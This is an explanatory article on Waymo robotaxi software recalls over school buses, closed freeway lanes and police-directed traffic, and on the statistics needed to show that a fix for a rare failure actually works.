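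Releasing an update in stages limits the harm from a bad version, but a small first stage gathers little evidence about rare failures. Suppose a fleet meets 2,000 stopped school buses a week and 5 percent of the cars get the new software first. Those cars meet 100 buses a week. If the old fault occurs once in 1,000 encounters and the update doesn't fix it, the first failure will appear after ten weeks on average. A first stage of a week or two can catch an update that makes cars brake for shadows every day, but it can't confirm that a rare fault is fixed.

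### Recalls without a workshop

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must notify NHTSA and correct the defect free of charge. This is called a recall even when the fix is a software download and no car goes back to a workshop. The download may come before the recall filing. Waymo, which owns all its driverless cars, finished updating them for the school bus fault about three weeks before it filed the recall.

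The company then has to report on its progress. NHTSA required eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter about one of Waymo's recalls. Such reports mainly track how many vehicles have had the repair, which is useful when millions of owners have to visit a dealer. But a robotaxi company can repair 100 percent of its vehicles in two weeks, and that percentage doesn't show whether the repair works.

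If failures continue, NHTSA can open a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. It can demand records, and a company that doesn't answer fully risks a fine. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which NHTSA sent to Waymo during an earlier investigation, lists the same maximum daily fine as for unreported crashes and a limit of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA can also ask a court for an injunction. If it finds the remedy inadequate, it can press the company to recall the vehicles again, or hold a hearing and order the company to do more.

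States control where driverless cars may operate and can act faster. Since April 2026, California has been able to restrict a fleet in targeted ways, such as by banning it from one type of road, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency, investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't order them.

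In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles because Autopilot, its basic driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on the driver. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, citing crashes in cars that already had the update. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part. When a driver supervises the car, a remedy may have to change what the driver does, and testing the software alone can't confirm that it has.

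### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a hinged sign on the bus's side. Waymo's cars had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These features caused no known problems at school bus stops until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do.

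Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that, with the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as being in the way and drive on while children were boarding. By this account, the fault was a regression, in which an improvement to one part of the system made a harmless feature of another part dangerous.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The new release reaches most of the fleet |
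| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then proceeds too early |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after television footage from Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a correction outside its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | The correction reaches all affected cars in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
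| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas |
| 25 March | Another car does the same |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles |

Most of the public counts come from Austin's school district, whose buses carry cameras. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the district recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November 2025. In one case, a Waymo car passed a school bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road, according to the district's letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district told NHTSA of five incidents in November, after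 Waymo said it had updated the software. The same article says Waymo believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers.

If those five are among the 19, they all happened before the update reached the last car on 17 November. Some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software, so these incidents are only weak evidence that the correction failed.

Later violations are stronger evidence. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the total at 24 by mid-January, though *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives 23. Allowing for holidays, the last five of the 24 occurred within about six school weeks, or about 0.8 a week, compared with 1.5 a week before. If the update had changed nothing, a drop at least this large would happen by chance about one time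 in six. The Austin figures up to January are therefore consistent with a partial improvement or none.

Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault it had corrected. Even if all 12 came from Austin, seven of the district's 19 violations remain unexplained. School bus drivers care whether a car passes them illegally, whatever the reason, so monitoring after a correction has to cover every illegal pass, including those the diagnosed fault doesn't explain.

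On 12 January, a Waymo car failed in the same way for a different reason. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

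Retraining the planner would not have prevented this, because the car had already made the right choice and a person overruled it. A better correction might be to keep the car stopped whenever its cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the remote assistant answers, or to require a second opinion. The five human drivers also matter when interpreting Waymo's comparison, because a fleet can be better than human drivers at this task and still break the law often enough to need a recall.

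In a statement printed in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said it had also worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", and that it had seen a material improvement since its software changes. The focus on lights suggests that recognizing the bus's signals was part of the problem, which would also fit the question the car sent to its remote assistant.

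The district also asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. In January, after the update and the recall, it again asked Waymo to stop during school travel times. School buses run at known hours on known routes, so they were easier to avoid than a flood. A narrower rule, such as avoiding the streets on bus routes at those hours, would have reduced service less.

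In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into the software update that Waymo reported complete on 17 November 2025. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified took place after that date. The total number of incidents isn't public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Opening a query doesn't mean that NHTSA has found that the remedy failed.

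Finding that most violations came after an update also means little unless we know how long each period was and how many buses the cars met. Suppose a fleet commits 12 violations in the eight weeks before an update and 18 in the 16 weeks after it. Most of the violations came after the update, but the weekly rate fell by a quarter. If the fleet also grew and met 50 percent more buses each week, the rate per bus halved. That is an improvement, but parents expect more from a completed recall.

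Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026 (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* is the source for the March violation in the table.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 freeway failures on three days in spring 2026. On 11 April, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how well its cars recognised closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

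The next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found and addressed the causes. On 8 June it decided to issue a recall. In the first version of its filing, dated 17 June, Waymo promised only better performance in and around construction zones. In the 2 July version, it explained that the new software was better at recognizing construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed how it identified planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

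All 3,871 cars had the new software by 29 June. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, before every car had the update, and the filing does not specify whether only updated cars returned. Freedom Bunker reports that freeway driving resumed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix. The June date may refer to driving without paying passengers.

The failures came back in the autumn. Eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarizes the next recall filing. The last three are probably the cars that entered roadworks on US Route 101 near Burlingame, although Potter dates that event to 5 November.

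On another freeway, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic while officers cleared debris. Freedom Bunker reports that several officers had to use their cars to block the Waymo.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes a spokesperson who called the repeated entries "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban stays in force until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. It filed a second recall, 26E086, on 19 November while still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. That recall covers all 4,488 vehicles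 in the driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. None of the 24 incidents in the two freeway recalls caused a reported collision.

Waymo's filing leaves open whether the cars in May put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, didn't recognize the construction zone, or both. If a car recognizes the cones but puts more weight on leaving a lane with a hazard in it, its priorities need to change. That change won't help if the car doesn't recognize the closure, because it then needs better perception. The June software was meant to correct both faults, but nobody outside the company can tell which one survived, or whether the autumn incidents had a third cause.

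Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, had already criticized Waymo's approach after the first freeway recall. His *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* pointed out that Waymo took no apparent action right after the first incident in April, and that its measures after the next five didn't prevent the seven in May. His criticism fits the April response well, since a month later the cars were driving into construction zones in another state. It fits the June remedy less well, because Waymo kept its cars off freeways for five weeks and changed the driving software, though that remedy didn't last either.

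Unlike seven human drivers, the seven cars that failed in one day all ran the same software. A layout of cones that misleads one car is therefore likely to mislead the next, so the first entry should be enough to close that stretch of road to the rest of the fleet within minutes, before anyone has worked out the cause.

### A hidden officer and a closed gate

The other recall of November 2026, 26E087, concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. On 8 May, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies. This looks like a failure of memory, since the car responded to the signal but stopped following it once the officer was out of sight. Waymo began updating the fleet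 in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. A restriction would have been difficult because officers may start directing traffic anywhere after a crash or a power cut.

The best candidate for a lasting fix is an older one, made after Waymo's cars had collided with gates, chains and similar barriers, without injuring anyone. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* limits the defect to software that predates the company's 7 November 2024 release. None of the Waymo recalls described above concerns gates or chains. This is only weak evidence that the fix worked, because a recall requires somebody to notice the failures first, and nobody has published how many gates the cars have encountered since.

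### How many clean encounters are enough

The number of encounters matters because a rare failure can stay away by luck. If a car fails with probability $p$ each time it meets the situation, and the encounters are independent, the chance of $n$ encounters without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce such a run only 5 percent of the time:

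$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if software has no failures in n encounters, the developer can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in n. Suppose the old software failed once in 1,000 encounters. After 3,000 encounters without a failure, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the new software fails less often than that. Showing a tenfold improvement, to below 1 in 10,000, takes 30,000 encounters without a failure.

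How long that takes depends on how common the situation is. Blad quotes Waymo as saying that its cars meet "thousands" of school buses a week, and the table uses the low end of that range. The other frequencies are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Encounters per week | Time to show any improvement | Time to show a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school bus | 2,000 | 1.5 weeks | 15 weeks |
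| Closed freeway lane | 200 | 15 weeks | 2.9 years |
| Officer directing traffic | 100 | 30 weeks | 5.8 years |
| Flooded fast road | 2 | 29 years | 288 years |

For the last three rows, waiting for proof from road driving isn't practical. The developer has to rely on simulation, staged tests on a closed track and continued restrictions, and should describe the remedy as untested on the road until there have been enough encounters.

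The test is also hard to pass, even for an update that works. If an update cuts the failure rate to 1 in 10,000, the fleet will average three failures in 30,000 encounters and has only a 5 percent chance of having none. For a 90 percent chance of no failures, the true rate would have to be about 1 in 285,000. One failure doesn't rule out a tenfold improvement, but it raises the upper bound on the failure rate from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the developer needs about 47,000 encounters instead of 30,000 to show that improvement.

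A developer can detect a failed fix sooner than it can confirm a successful one. If an update has no effect and the fault still occurs once in 1,000 encounters, the fleet has a 95 percent chance of at least one failure within 3,000 encounters. The developer can therefore set an early alarm, for instance by restoring the restriction after the first failure in that period, and otherwise continue counting towards the stricter target.

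The same check works for Waymo's school bus record since March, with weeks in place of encounters. The company counted 12 citations for the original fault between 25 September and 14 November 2025, or about 1.7 a week. It reports none from April to early November 2026, a period with roughly 20 school weeks. By the rule of three, the new rate is below $3/20$, or 0.15 a week, so the rate fell at least elevenfold. This would hold even if only one violation in ten led to a citation, as long as that share stayed the same.

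This figure is less reliable than the arithmetic suggests. It rests on Waymo's own statement, and schools or police may have checked fewer buses, or the cars may have avoided bus routes. The clean period also starts just after the last known failure, which can make the fix look more effective than it was, because even an unimproved fleet will have some quiet stretches. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing the start date before looking at the data. Still, 20 weeks is a long quiet stretch for a fleet that used to receive 1.7 citations a week. Most likely, the November 2025 update was not enough on its own and later changes helped.

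The freeway incidents violate the assumption of independence. If 50 cars pass the same closure without entering it, the developer learns a lot about that closure but little about the next one. Similarly, the seven cars of 18 May are closer to one failure than to seven. For roadworks, it makes sense to count separate closures, though the smaller numbers mean it takes longer to gather enough evidence. The 11 autumn incidents in the second recall all date from October or later, so the June remedy may have seemed to work for its first two or three months.

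These calculations all require the number of encounters, which companies seldom publish. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, and also requested complaints, citations and video.

### What the crash record can settle

Waymo's overall safety record is much better than one might expect from its recalls. Potter reports that Waymo, in its own comparison with human benchmarks, claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer injury crashes over its driverless miles. NPR noted in December 2025 that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the rate per million miles has been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' analysis of federal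 data in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

This crash record is good evidence about overall driving safety, but it can't show whether a particular correction worked. The school bus violations and freeway entries caused no reported collisions, so Waymo's crash rate would have been the same without them. Driving past children leaving a bus is still a serious risk, and a fleet that does it often enough will eventually hit someone. Regulators were therefore right to act on these failures despite the crash record, which the failures don't disprove.

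The recalls are also limited evidence about imitation learning. Waymo's system doesn't rely on imitation alone, and the company left the field for the cause of the defect blank in its filings on school buses, floods and freeway closures. Elsewhere in the school bus filing, Waymo traces the fault to a change in prediction but doesn't identify the training method or data involved. The recalls show that a learned driving system may repeat a failure after an update, but not that copying human drivers caused the failure.

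One crash shows why a comparison with human drivers needs care. On 23 January 2026, a child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo, quoted by Blad, said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its peer-reviewed model. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so the faster reaction may have spared her a worse injury.

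That comparison starts with both drivers in the same situation, so it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph past a double-parked car while children were arriving at school. With constant braking over the same distance, a car's initial speed $v_0$ and final speed $v_f$ satisfy $v_f^2=v_0^2-k$, where $k$ is fixed by the braking. Waymo's figures give a $k$ of at least $17^2-6^2=253$, so a car travelling at 15.9 mph would have stopped before reaching her. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools at these hours, including whether they keep to the speed limit.
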